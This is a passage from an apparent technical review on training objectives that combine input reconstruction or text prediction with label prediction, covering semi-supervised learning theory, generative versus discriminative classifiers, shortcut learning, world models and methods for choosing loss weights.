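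Labels can also help protect a skill while a model trains on text. *Priming* (2026) trained language models on long documents, with instruction data making up under 0.2% of the mixture, and this prevented the models from getting worse at short texts. A model can also keep its general ability without a text loss. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* describes a method that averages the gradients of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at every step. It avoided the usual decline in general ability, which the paper attributes to the reinforcement signal keeping the model near its original behaviour.

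### Evidence about the representation

Nearly all of these results are scores on tests or losses on held-out text. They show what a model can do, but seldom how its internal activity changed. A model that fails a task after fine-tuning may have lost the information it needs, or may still hold it but no longer use it in its answers.

Two studies offer partial evidence on whether the text loss preserves pretrained features. Radford and colleagues copied different numbers of pretrained layers into the model before fine-tuning, and each extra layer improved the results, by up to 9% in total on MNLI. Pretraining had evidently put useful information in every layer, but they didn't run the test both with and without the text loss. Huerta-Enochian and Ko measured how far the weights moved from their pretrained values, but that distance doesn't show which features survived.

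Chatterjee and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to prompts and answers before and after instruction tuning. Training on answers alone left the probability of the answers about the same in most models but made the prompts less probable. With the best weights, the prompts became more probable in the Llama and Gemma models. So a loss that excludes the prompt can still change how well the model predicts it, though these probabilities describe the model's output, not its inner layers.

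Shi and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Guande He, Jianfei Chen and Jun Zhu kept training a model to predict hidden words during fine-tuning, to preserve its pretrained features, and found better accuracy and calibration. Feng and colleagues theorise that early exposure works because the model stores the skill in specialised features that later training disturbs less. Their experiments support this theory only indirectly, by measuring losses. Researchers could test it directly by training linear probes on the same layers of models with and without early exposure, before and after the later fine-tuning.

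## When does learning from inputs improve prediction, and when does it harm it?

To predict a label, a model needs p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input. Inputs without labels give information only about p(x), which describes how common each kind of input is, so they can improve prediction only if p(x) is related to p(y | x). Language models that kept predicting text while they learned from labels did better on some tasks and no better on others.

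### Clusters that match the labels and clusters that don't

Suppose each input has two measurements, x₁ and x₂. The x₁ values form two equally common clusters centred at −3 and 3, each a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The x₂ values form a single bell curve centred at 0, also with a standard deviation of 1. With enough unlabelled inputs, a model can easily find the two clusters.

If the label is the cluster an input came from, one labelled example per cluster is almost enough. The model draws the boundary at x₁ = 0 and misclassifies about 0.1% of new inputs. If the label is instead positive whenever x₂ is above 0, each cluster contains equal numbers of positive and negative inputs, and a classifier that gives every cluster a single label is right half the time. Because p(x) is identical in the two cases, no amount of unlabelled data can show which one applies.

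*Minimax Lower Bounds for Realizable Transductive Classification* (2016) proves that for any method that uses unlabelled data, there are problems on which it does no better than some method that ignores that data. Every gain therefore depends on an assumption about how inputs and labels are linked. The usual one is the cluster assumption, that inputs in the same cluster have the same label. A related assumption is that the boundary between classes runs through regions with few inputs.

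### How quickly each kind of classifier learns

Learning about the inputs can also help when every example has a label. A *generative* classifier learns p(x | y), how probable each input is within each class, and how common each class is. It then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable class for a new input. A *discriminative* classifier learns p(y | x) directly. The generative classifier maximises the joint probability of input and label, which corresponds to w = 0.5 when the losses are negative log-probabilities, while the discriminative classifier has w = 1.

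*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares naive Bayes, a generative classifier that assumes the inputs are independent within each class, with logistic regression, a discriminative classifier. Both predict from the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs, so they differ only in how they choose the weights.

With unlimited data, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes, because it finds the best possible weighted sum of the inputs and naive Bayes may not. But naive Bayes can get close to its own best error with far fewer examples. With n input features, it may need a number of examples proportional to log n, while logistic regression needs a number proportional to n.

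The logarithm appears because naive Bayes estimates each of its probabilities separately, by counting. If it estimates a proportion from k examples, the chance of an error larger than 0.1 is at most 2e^(−0.02k). With n yes/no inputs and two classes, there are 2n proportions to estimate. Having k of at least 50 · ln(80n) is enough to keep the chance of even one such error to at most 5%. That is about 450 examples per class for 100 inputs and about 680 for 10,000 inputs.

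Accurate proportions don't guarantee accurate predictions, because naive Bayes sums a term for each of the n inputs, and small errors in those terms can accumulate. Ng and Jordan therefore also require that the sum is seldom close enough to zero for the errors to change its sign. This holds if a fixed fraction of the inputs carries information about the label and the inputs aren't too strongly correlated within a class, because the sum then usually grows in proportion to n. The argument doesn't apply if only five inputs out of 10,000 matter.

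Ng and Jordan compared naive Bayes and logistic regression on 15 public datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each. Their results supported the idea that naive Bayes predicts better with few training examples and logistic regression predicts better with more.

### When more data make a classifier worse

*Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models* (Cozman et al., 2003) shows that adding unlabelled data can raise a classifier's error even when extra labelled data would lower it.

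The cause is easiest to see by writing the loss in terms of the label weight. Suppose a share λ of the examples has labels. A labelled example contributes −log p(x, y) to the loss, which is −log p(x) − log p(y | x), and an unlabelled example contributes −log p(x). The average loss per example is therefore

−average of log p(x) − λ · average of log p(y | x)

The share of examples that have labels acts as a label multiplier. The label weight w is 0.5 if every example has a label and about 0.01 if one in a hundred does. Collecting more unlabelled data therefore lowers the label weight, even though the researcher never set one.

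As with the topic models earlier, adding unlabelled data does no harm if the model is correct, and it makes the model's estimates more precise. If the model is misspecified, adding unlabelled data can move the solution away from the one that predicts best, and collecting more data does not remove the resulting error.

The example with two measurements shows how much unlabelled inputs can harm prediction. The label is positive when x₂ is above 0, and the model assumes one round cluster per class, with a standard deviation of 1 and the two centres on opposite sides of zero. When every example has a label, the best centres are (0, 0.8) and (0, −0.8), and the model classifies every input correctly. When one unlabelled input is added for every labelled one, the best centres move to about (1.5, 0.4) and (−1.5, −0.4). The model then classifies almost entirely by x₁, and its accuracy falls to about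 50%, no better than guessing.

Giving each class two clusters solves the problem in this example. The model can then account for the gap in x₁ within each class, so describing the inputs no longer conflicts with separating the labels. Another option is to set the balance deliberately instead of letting the amount of unlabelled data determine it. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Hybrid Generative/Discriminative Methods*, Druck, Pal and colleagues explored the trade-off between a discriminative loss on the labelled data and a generative loss on all the data.

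### How much unlabelled data can add when the model is right

Even a correct model has a limit on what it can gain from combining the two kinds of data. Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues (2023), in *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?*, studied two round clusters with a standard deviation of 1 in d dimensions, where each cluster is one class and its centre is a distance s from zero. They focused on s ≤ 1, where the clusters overlap heavily. Take n labelled and u unlabelled examples. Ignoring constant factors and a term that all three share, the lowest achievable errors, beyond what even the perfect classifier would make, are:

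- **Labels only:** d / (s·n)
- **Inputs only, with labels used just to name the clusters:** d / (s³·u)
- **Both:** d / (s·n + s³·u)

An unlabelled example is therefore worth about s² labelled ones. At s = 0.5, it takes about four unlabelled examples to match one labelled example. These formulas apply only if there are enough unlabelled examples to locate the clusters and enough labelled ones to identify each cluster's class reliably.

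The error from using both, as a fraction of the error from labels only, is n / (n + s²u). As a fraction of the error from inputs only, it is s²u / (n + s²u). The two fractions add up to 1, so they can't both be small. For 1,000 labelled examples at s = 0.5, they are:

| Unlabelled examples | Error compared with labels only | Error compared with inputs only |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 4,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
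| 400,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Choosing the better of the two kinds of training comes within a constant factor of the best possible result, but Țifrea and colleagues show that combining them can do better in practice. They took a weighted average of a classifier trained on labels and one trained on inputs. With 20 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled examples in two dimensions, the average beat both classifiers at every separation they tried, and the gain was largest at moderate separations. It also beat both in tests on ten real datasets, five from a public repository and five made from pairs of handwritten digits. So did self-training, in which a model labels the unlabelled inputs and then learns from those labels.

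The analysis also shows that adding labels soon stops reducing the error in staged training, where a method finds the boundary from inputs alone and uses labels only to name the two sides. With a fixed set of unlabelled inputs, even unlimited labels make such a method no better than unsupervised training with the sides named correctly.

### Whether the label causes the input

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argue in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that the direction of cause and effect helps predict whether clusters like those in these examples are likely to match the labels.

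When a person writes a 7 by hand, the intention to write that digit produces the image, so the label causes the input. The data depend on how often people write each digit, p(y), and on how the hand turns an intention into an image, p(x | y). Schölkopf and colleagues assume that these are independent, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other. But p(x) and p(y | x) both depend on p(x | y), so learning more about p(x) can give information about p(y | x).

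When the input causes the label, p(x) and p(y | x) are assumed to be independent, so unlabelled inputs, which only give information about p(x), don't help a model learn p(y | x). Predicting how cells splice a genetic sequence is one example. The basic splicing mechanism may be the same across species even though the sequences differ, so collecting more sequences gives no information about how splicing works.

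*Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) concludes more cautiously that unlabelled inputs may help in the other direction, when the label causes the input. In the earlier example where x₂ alone sets the label, the input causes the label and the clusters don't help, as this argument predicts.

Schölkopf and colleagues tested the idea by sorting datasets from three earlier studies by causal direction. They grouped datasets in which the label and the inputs share a common cause with those in which the label causes the inputs.

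| Earlier results | Label causes inputs, or both share a cause | Inputs cause the label |
|---|---|---|
| 8 classification datasets, 11 methods | most improved | no significant gain (1 dataset) |
| 26 classification datasets, self-training | several improved | no significant gain (3 datasets) |
| 31 regression datasets | error fell in all 7 (p = 0.016) | little change (9 datasets, p = 0.65) |

(Some datasets were too unclear to sort.)

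The pattern fits the prediction, but the evidence is thin. Sorting the datasets was a matter of judgement, although Schölkopf and colleagues sorted the regression datasets before analysing them. Their test on seven datasets gave a p-value of 0.016, the smallest possible with that sample size. The lack of a significant gain on nine datasets doesn't show that there was no gain. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar results in language processing. *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a Bayesian learner and adds that extra examples of the cause may even slow learning.

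Unlabelled inputs can help a model with limited capacity even when they carry no information about how the label depends on them. Suppose the label is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and have variances 4 and 1. Then x₁ accounts for 80% of the variation in the label, so a model that can keep only one input should keep x₁. The model can estimate the variances from unlabelled inputs, and they favour x₁ as long as there is no reason to expect a larger coefficient on x₂. With only a few labels and no unlabelled inputs, the model might choose wrongly.

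Diagnosing an infection from a fever and abnormal blood counts means inferring a cause from its effects, whereas forecasting a stroke from smoking and high blood pressure means predicting an effect from some of its causes. By this argument, unlabelled medical records should help more with diagnosis than with forecasting. The difference may be small, though, because records also contain symptoms of existing disease that share a cause with the later event.

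### Generative and discriminative text classifiers

Ng and Jordan's result concerns linear classifiers. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, tested whether it extends to transformers. They trained text classifiers from scratch on nine datasets, including news topics, film reviews and hate speech. The training sets ranged from 128 examples to the full data, and the networks had 1, 6 or 12 layers. With three repeats of every setting, they ran 2,835 experiments on five methods:

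- The encoder is an ordinary discriminative classifier (w = 1).
- The label-first language model reads the label and then predicts the text. To classify a text, it tries every label and picks the one that makes the text most probable.
- The label-last language model predicts the text and then the label.
- The masked model hides 15% of the tokens and restores them. To classify, it fills in a blank after the words "The label is".
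- The diffusion model learns to recover a text and its label from versions with more and more tokens hidden.

The best method depended on both the number of examples and the size of the network.

| Network | Few examples | Many examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | all near chance | encoder best |
| 6 layers | diffusion best | encoder overtakes diffusion |
| 12 layers | label-first and diffusion beat the encoder | masked model best |

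The middle row shows the pattern that Ng and Jordan described. In the smallest network, the generative methods never had an advantage, which fits the earlier finding that a small network can't do well on both objectives. In the largest network, a method that learns from the inputs performed best even with all the data. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares classifiers of the same form with unlimited data. Kasa and colleagues suggest that restoring hidden words acts as a regulariser and guides training towards better solutions, an explanation they take from a 2010 study of unsupervised pretraining by Dumitru Erhan and others.

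The label-first model generally performed better than the label-last model when examples were scarce, and worse when they were plentiful.

Kasa and colleagues then deleted random words from the test texts and recorded how much deletion lowered each 12-layer model's score by 10%. It took 54% deletion for the diffusion model, 51% for the encoder, 38% for the label-first model and 34% for the masked model. The masked model was the most accurate on clean text but the least robust to missing words. Training on inputs made a model robust to missing words only when the inputs were heavily corrupted during training.

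All of these models started from random weights, so the results apply most directly to specialised text for which no suitable pretrained model exists.

### Shortcuts

Random deletion is a mild test because the remaining words are still linked to the labels. A harder test breaks a link that the model has learned. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a classifier can score well by using the background.

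A discriminative classifier can stop learning once it has a good shortcut, because it already predicts most training examples correctly and their loss is so close to zero that they barely change its weights. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, proposed that a generative classifier would keep learning because it has to model the whole input, for example a bird as well as the background. They trained an image generator for each image task and a language model for the text task, all from scratch, and chose the label that made the input most probable.

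The experiments used five datasets in which test conditions differ from training. For four of them, the shifted score is accuracy on the group of examples where the classifier does worst. For the tissue slides, it is accuracy on slides from a hospital that wasn't in the training data. The first and last columns give accuracy in per cent on data like the training data and then on the shifted data.

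| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Best method designed against shortcuts (shifted only) | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (Waterbirds) | 88.8 / 32.2 | 32.9 | 96.8 / 79.4 |
| Hair colour (CelebA) | 92.4 / 50.5 | 68.9 | 91.2 / 69.4 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 95.2 / 78.3 | 78.3 | 98.3 / 90.8 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 51.1 / 27.5 | 31.8 | 62.8 / 35.8 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 90.6 / 53.3 | 58.1 | 79.8 / 61.4 |

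The generative classifier had the best accuracy under distribution shift on all five datasets. Its advantage ranged from 47 points on the bird images to half a point on hair colour. On the comments, its accuracy on ordinary data was almost 11 points lower than the standard classifier's. The image comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because the models differed in architecture. The generator had 395 million weights and the standard classifier had 26 million. Li and colleagues trained larger classifiers and found no improvement, so size is an unlikely explanation, but the two kinds of network still differ in design.

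The comments allow a cleaner comparison, because Li and colleagues trained the same language model with three objectives.

| Objective | Ordinary accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Label given text | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| Text, then label | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| Label, then text | 79.8 | 61.4 |

Adding text prediction before the label made almost no difference. The text-then-label and label-then-text objectives both maximise the joint probability of text and label, because log p(x) + log p(y | x) equals log p(y) + log p(x | y), but the model uses the label differently in each. When the label comes last, it is one token among many, and a few telltale words can be enough to predict it. When it comes first, the model uses it to predict every later word, so the classification depends on the whole text. Including the inputs in a joint objective therefore doesn't by itself remove shortcuts.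 Most of the joint models described so far, with a decoder and a prediction head on one encoder, resemble the text-then-label version.

A model can learn about every feature and still rely on some more than others. Li and colleagues explain this with a simulation that has two useful features, a core feature and a shortcut, with the rest being noise. The core feature has an average of 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, with standard deviation σ. The shortcut is 1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. They compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, a generative classifier that fits one bell curve per class with a shared spread. If features are independent within each class, linear discriminant analysis weights each one by the difference between the class averages divided by the variance within classes.

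With σ = 0.15, the core feature's weight is 2/0.0225 = 89, and the shortcut's is 1.6/0.36 = 4.4. The shortcut therefore has almost no influence. In the simulation, the generative classifier learned to ignore it from as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. With σ = 0.6, the core feature's weight drops to 5.6, only slightly larger than the shortcut's. Even with unlimited data, the generative classifier is right on only 63% of the examples in which the shortcut is misleading, compared with 95% for a classifier that uses the core feature alone. Li and colleagues found that logistic regression beat the generative classifier on both ordinary and shifted data when σ = 0.6.

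Generative classifiers avoid shortcuts when the real signal is more consistent within each class than the shortcut. If a disease looks different in every patient but each hospital's scanner leaves the same mark on all its images, a generative classifier could rely on the mark.

### Agents that learn from images and rewards

Some AI agents learn from images and a reward, such as a game score. Many train a *world model*, which compresses each image into a representation and predicts how that representation will change after an action. The model usually learns to reconstruct the image and predict the reward under a joint loss, with the reward serving as the label.

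The case for reconstruction is strongest when rewards are rare. If an agent earns a reward only when it reaches a goal, the reward is zero at nearly every step, and a model that always predicts zero has a very low loss without representing anything. To reconstruct an image, the model must predict thousands of numbers at every step, including those that show the position of objects that will matter later. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) describes an agent whose world model learns by reconstructing images and predicting rewards. After 10 million steps in a game with many separate achievements, the agent became the first method to pass human experts on the overall achievement score. Reconstruction can therefore support strong play, though this result doesn't isolate its contribution.

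Reconstruction can harm prediction when the images contain a lot of irrelevant movement. The squared error weights every pixel equally, so if the agent fills 5% of the image, the background accounts for 95% of the pixels to be reconstructed. If the background is still, the decoder can store it in its weights, and the representation needs almost no information about it. But the representation has to encode a moving background, because it differs in every image.

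*Contrastive World Models* (2026) replaces reconstruction with a contrastive loss that matches the model's states and actions to small patches of later images. In tests with simulated robots, this performed as well as reconstruction in clean scenes and significantly better in scenes with simple distractions or with real video playing in the background. Training was also more efficient without a decoder. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) likewise argues that reconstruction often wastes capacity on details such as backgrounds. It adds that many of the alternatives depend on altered copies of the images, which it avoids by training the representation to avoid redundancy.

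*Segment to Focus* (2026) shows what the representation has to encode in a related kind of model, which infers the action taken between one video frame and the next. When the loss covered the whole image, the model reproduced the distracting video, the camera shake and random changes in the agent's colour almost perfectly. When the loss was restricted to a mask around the agent, the agent stayed sharp and everything else became a blurred texture. The mask works because it contains information about what matters, so it partly serves as a label. An agent trained this way can't learn about anything the mask leaves out, such as an obstacle in the background.

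### Conditions for a gain

Taken together, these results suggest four conditions that affect whether learning from inputs will improve prediction.

| Condition | More likely to help | More likely to harm or do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | few labels, or rewards at few steps | enough labels to learn the boundary directly |
| Match between model and data | clusters follow the labels, or the label causes the inputs | the model is too simple, and the largest differences are unrelated to the label |
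| Shift at test time | the real signal is more consistent than the shortcut, and the label has to explain the whole input | the shortcut is more consistent, or the label is only one more thing to predict |
| Capacity | a large network or representation | a small one, especially if the inputs contain a lot of irrelevant change |

Researchers most want to use unlabelled data when labels are scarce, but that is also when a misspecified model does the most damage, because the few labels have little weight in the joint likelihood. In the two-cluster example, the labels protected the classifier only when nearly all the examples had them. The number of labels also affects which form of generative training works best. Putting the label before the input helped with few examples and under distribution shift, while putting it after the input gave better accuracy on large amounts of ordinary data.

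## How should the loss weight be chosen?

The label weight partly determines whether learning from the inputs helps prediction, but researchers can't reuse a good weight from another study without adjusting it if the losses are in different units.

### Putting the losses on a common scale

Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, trained a network to predict, from a street photograph, how far away each point is and what kind of object it belongs to. They observed that the best weight depends on whether distance is measured in metres, centimetres or millimetres. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies a squared error by 10,000, so if the two loss weights sum to 1, a weight of 0.5 on that error would have to fall to about 0.0001 to keep the same balance.

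A common remedy is to divide each loss by a typical value. *GradNorm* (Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2017) uses the loss at the start of training. For a classifier with C classes, it suggests log C, the cross-entropy of a uniform guess. For squared error, dividing by the starting loss is much the same as dividing by the target's variance, as principal covariates regression does. *Multi Task Denoiser Training for Solving Linear Inverse Problems* (2025) instead divides each loss by its value in an earlier training run, which gives a very large weight to any loss that ended near zero.

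The networks of Rathjens and Wiskott had a reconstruction error of 0.1 and a cross-entropy of 2.3, the values used earlier. If each loss is divided by its value, an even split is equivalent to w = 0.04 on the raw losses. Their compromise of w = 0.1 on the raw losses becomes 0.72 on the scaled losses, so it favoured the labels.

Equal losses still don't guarantee equal influence, because training responds to the gradient of a loss, not its size. *D2ML* (2026) describes a model that predicts results from three stages of drug screening. One stage made up 82.2% of the total loss but only 14.5% of the summed gradient sizes in the shared part of the network. This may be partly because that stage used soft labels, which are probabilities instead of yes/no answers. If the label is 50%, even a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.69 nats, which adds to the loss but not to the gradient.

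Wilkins, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Information Preservation and Disentanglement in Self-Supervised Music Representation Learning*, scaled their two losses to a similar size before comparing weights. They paired recordings of single notes from the same family of instruments. Each representation had two halves, one for what the pair shared (the instrument) and one for what differed (mainly the pitch). The first loss measured how well the model rebuilt the input. The second trained the shared halves to be similar, the remaining halves to be different, or both. To match the losses in size, they multiplied the reconstruction loss by a factor they chose for each version of the model. They then tried six weights from 0 to 1, for 54 models in all.

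The best compromise put a weight of 0.6 on reconstruction. Its accuracy was 71% for pitch and 94% for instrument, about the same as with reconstruction alone (70% and 95%), but the model separated the two kinds of information better. The pitch half was 10 points better at pitch than the instrument half, and the instrument half was 17 points better at instruments than the pitch half, whereas reconstruction alone gave almost no difference. Neither loss involves predicting a label, so 0.6 is not a label weight, but the same rescaling works for a joint objective. The sweep used only one model per setting, so it can't separate small differences between weights from chance.

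### Fewer labels need a larger multiplier

The label weight falls when only some of the inputs have labels, as described in the last section. Hughes and colleagues point out that the multiplier must then increase to compensate.

For example, suppose 1,000 documents each contribute 500 nats to the input loss, and each label contributes 0.5 nats. With every document labelled and a multiplier of 100, the inputs contribute 500,000 nats and the labels 50,000. If only 100 documents have labels, the labels contribute 5,000. Raising the multiplier to 1,000 restores their contribution to 50,000 and raises w from 0.990 to 0.999. Code that averages the label loss over only the labelled documents already makes this adjustment, so raising the multiplier as well would give the labels ten times the intended weight.

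The larger multiplier restores the labels' influence but not the information lost with the removed labels. Each remaining label counts ten times as much, so the model can more easily overfit those 100 documents.

### Stating a requirement instead of a weight

Prediction-constrained training starts by requiring a label loss of at most L, which Hughes and colleagues then replace with a multiplier on the label loss. One half of the link between the requirement and the multiplier is easy to prove. Suppose a model minimizes the weighted sum of the input and label losses for some multiplier, and its label loss is L. If another model described the inputs better with a label loss no higher than L, its weighted sum would be lower, which is impossible. The first model therefore describes the inputs best among all models that meet the requirement.

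The other half, that every requirement has a matching multiplier, holds for convex problems, in which the losses are bowl-shaped. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) show in *Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* that it can fail for non-convex problems. Hughes and colleagues also rely on this half, although their topic models aren't convex.

They also argue that a requirement is easier to state, because it has the same units as the quantity it limits, whereas a coefficient "has no meaning on its own". In the earlier example where the factor turns gradually, w = 0.8 left 13% of the label variation unexplained. If each loss is divided by its variance, w must be 0.44 to give the same factor, but the requirement "leave at most 13% unexplained" stays the same.

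A simple way to train under a constraint is to raise the constraint's multiplier while the model violates the requirement and lower it when the model meets the requirement with room to spare. Ramirez and colleagues tested this on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed coefficients, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target. The changing multiplier hit it for 15 of 20 step sizes, and the classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the closest fixed coefficient. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable coefficient. In another example, on making a network sparse, a search over fixed coefficients took seven training runs to reach the target, while a constrained method needed one.

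These tests didn't involve learned representations. The changing multiplier can also oscillate, and a model that meets a requirement on its training data may not meet it on new data. A weight may describe the problem better if a researcher has no natural threshold. For a joint objective, one way to get a threshold is to train a label-only model first and then decide how much of its accuracy to give up.

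### What a weighted sum can't reach

Every model that training could produce can be plotted as a point on a graph, with input error on the horizontal axis and label error on the vertical axis. A perfect model would be in the bottom left corner. The *trade-off curve*, or Pareto front, consists of the models for which neither error can fall without the other rising. The label weight sets the slope of a straight line, and the model that minimizes the weighted loss is the first point the line touches as it slides out from that corner.

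If the curve bends towards the corner, each point on it has the lowest joint loss at some weight. If it bends away from the corner, one of the ends has the lowest joint loss at every weight. Suppose the ends have errors of (0, 1) and (1, 0), and a middle model has errors of (0.71, 0.71). The middle model has a joint loss of 0.71 at every weight, while at least one of the ends has a joint loss of 0.5 or less. Minimizing the input error can still select the middle model if the label error is constrained to be at most 0.71. The jump in the two-input example is the borderline case, because its curve is a straight line.

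*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) works out when this happens in linear networks that predict several quantities from one shared representation. If the representation has at least as many dimensions as there are quantities, the curve shrinks to a single point, and any choice of weights reaches it. If the representation has only one dimension, weights can reach the whole curve only if flipping the signs of some predictions can make every pair positively correlated or uncorrelated. This is always possible for two quantities, so the problem can arise only with three or more, and it quickly becomes the usual case as the number grows.

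They then predicted the torques at three joints of a robot arm from one factor, using 100,000 random sets of weights. Nearly all the solutions favoured one or two joints. Two methods that look for steps lowering every loss at once found balanced solutions that no weighting had reached. Hu and colleagues suggest achieving the missing balance by choosing at random between two trained models for each input, which averages their errors. This works for prediction, but it gives a researcher two sets of factors instead of one balanced set.

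A joint objective with one input loss and one label loss is safer than the three-joint example, but deep networks aren't linear, and the curve can bow even with two losses. As Ramirez and colleagues note, checking for this would require already knowing the curve.

### Fixed and adaptive weights

Adaptive schemes set the weights during training. Kendall and colleagues treat each loss as a noisy measurement and learn its noise level σ. For a squared input error and a cross-entropy, they minimise

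input loss / (2σ₁²) + label loss / σ₂² + log σ₁ + log σ₂

The logarithms stop the noise levels from growing without limit. Solving for the best σ gives each loss a weight of one over twice its current value and leaves half the sum of the logarithms of the two losses to minimise. This *uncertainty weighting* is therefore equivalent to minimising the product of the losses, so their units no longer matter. But a loss that approaches zero gets an ever larger weight, as happens when a classifier fits its training labels perfectly. Chen and colleagues found that these weights grew too large too quickly and training soon deteriorated.

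Their alternative, GradNorm, compares gradients in the last layer that the tasks share. It adjusts the weights until each gradient has the size

average gradient size × (relative loss ratio)^α

where the loss ratio is the current loss divided by the starting loss, relative to the average over tasks. A task that is learning slowly therefore gets a larger gradient, and α sets how much larger. On photographs of rooms, GradNorm beat equal weights on all three tasks. Fixed weights derived from a GradNorm run did slightly better than GradNorm itself on two of them.

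Later comparisons cast doubt on adaptive schemes. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that none of the specialised methods they tested consistently beat a plain sum of the losses with standard regularisation. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate English into French and Chinese, giving French a fixed share of the loss weight, from 10% to 90%. Every adaptive method, including GradNorm, ended on the same trade-off curve between the two languages as the fixed shares, and in most runs its weights barely moved. Some methods more than halved the training speed. Using the same computing time to train a larger model improved translation into both languages.

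Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, ran the test closest to a joint objective. Each image contained two overlapping handwritten digits, and the network had to classify one and reconstruct the other. The table shows the percentage change in performance compared with using a separate network for each task.

| Weighting | Classification | Reconstruction | Average |
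|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | −1.0 | −16.9 | −9.0 |
| Random at every step | −1.1 | −19.5 | −10.3 |
| Uncertainty weighting | −1.1 | −26.3 | −13.7 |
| CAGrad (adjusts steps when gradients conflict) | −1.7 | −2.6 | −2.1 |
| Fixed weights taken from a CAGrad run | – | – | −3.3 |

Uncertainty weighting hurt reconstruction most, which fits the argument about losses near zero. Random weights, which *Multi-Task Learning for Heterogeneous Prediction from Video Game State with Transfer Learning* (2026) treats as a key baseline, did about as well as equal ones. The two tasks involved different digits, so they probably competed more than classifying and reconstructing the same image would.

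Fixed weights from an adaptive run also came close to the best adaptive method on street scenes and molecules. Gama and Grassi explain this by showing that the adaptive weights settle to steady values late in training. The molecule results were unstable, though, and weights taken from a run with a different learning rate gave average losses from 50% to 95%.

The results of these comparisons are more alike than their conclusions. Equal weights do badly when the losses differ a lot, but well-chosen fixed weights do nearly as well as anything else. An adaptive scheme is therefore mostly a way to find one reasonable balance with little compute, and that balance may not be the one the researcher wants. *AutoScale* (2025) describes finding good fixed weights with little compute as a major open problem, and proposes a way to do it within a single training run. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain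 Learning at Scale* (2023) found that the best weights change little with a network's depth and width, so weights found on a small network may also work for a large one. This is less certain for a joint objective, because Rathjens and Wiskott's smallest networks lost accuracy at label weights that did not harm larger ones.

### Choosing between trained models

Researchers often train models with several weights and keep the weight that gives the best validation accuracy. This method favours the labels, because accuracy doesn't measure how well the representation describes the inputs. In Rathjens and Wiskott's experiments, it would have selected w = 1. It selects a lower weight only when the input loss improves prediction. Researchers can't choose the weight by comparing joint losses either, because each weight defines a different loss.

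Combining several measures into a single score means weighting them, and the weights can change how methods rank. One adaptive method ranked above GradNorm when Xin and colleagues gave French 90% of the score, but below it when the shares were equal. A more transparent rule is to keep every loss weight that gives accuracy close enough to the best, then choose among them by a second criterion, most obviously input error. The refit test suits researchers who will interpret the decoder, and within-class variance suits those who need detail that the labels don't record.

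Another criterion is whether repeated runs find the same factors. In *Beyond Gaussian Worlds*, Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026) trained encoders on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. With identical settings, five of ten runs recovered the joint angles almost perfectly (R² of 0.996), while the other five averaged 0.60. A researcher who trained only once per weight could easily have rejected a good weight. But stable factors aren't necessarily useful, since PCA gives the same factors every time, even when they don't help predict the label.

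Nicollier and colleagues also found a way to locate good weights without labels. Their images showed an object from different directions, and the encoder had to recover the direction. One loss kept the representations of similar views close together, and the other spread all the representations evenly over a sphere. They tried six weights on the second loss, with three runs each. The lowest weight, 0.001, kept similar views close but gave a poor spread, while the highest, 0.5, gave the right spread but left similar views too far apart. Between 0.005 and 0.1, both losses were near their ideal values, and every run recovered the direction with an R² above 0.99. Both losses were needed to identify this range.

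They knew the ideal values because they had built the simulation and set how similar the paired views were. With real data, a researcher using a joint objective could get reference values by training two extra models, one only on the inputs and one only on the labels. A weight that keeps both losses close to these values sacrifices little on either. If no weight does, the representation may be too small, and enlarging it could help more than tuning the weight further.
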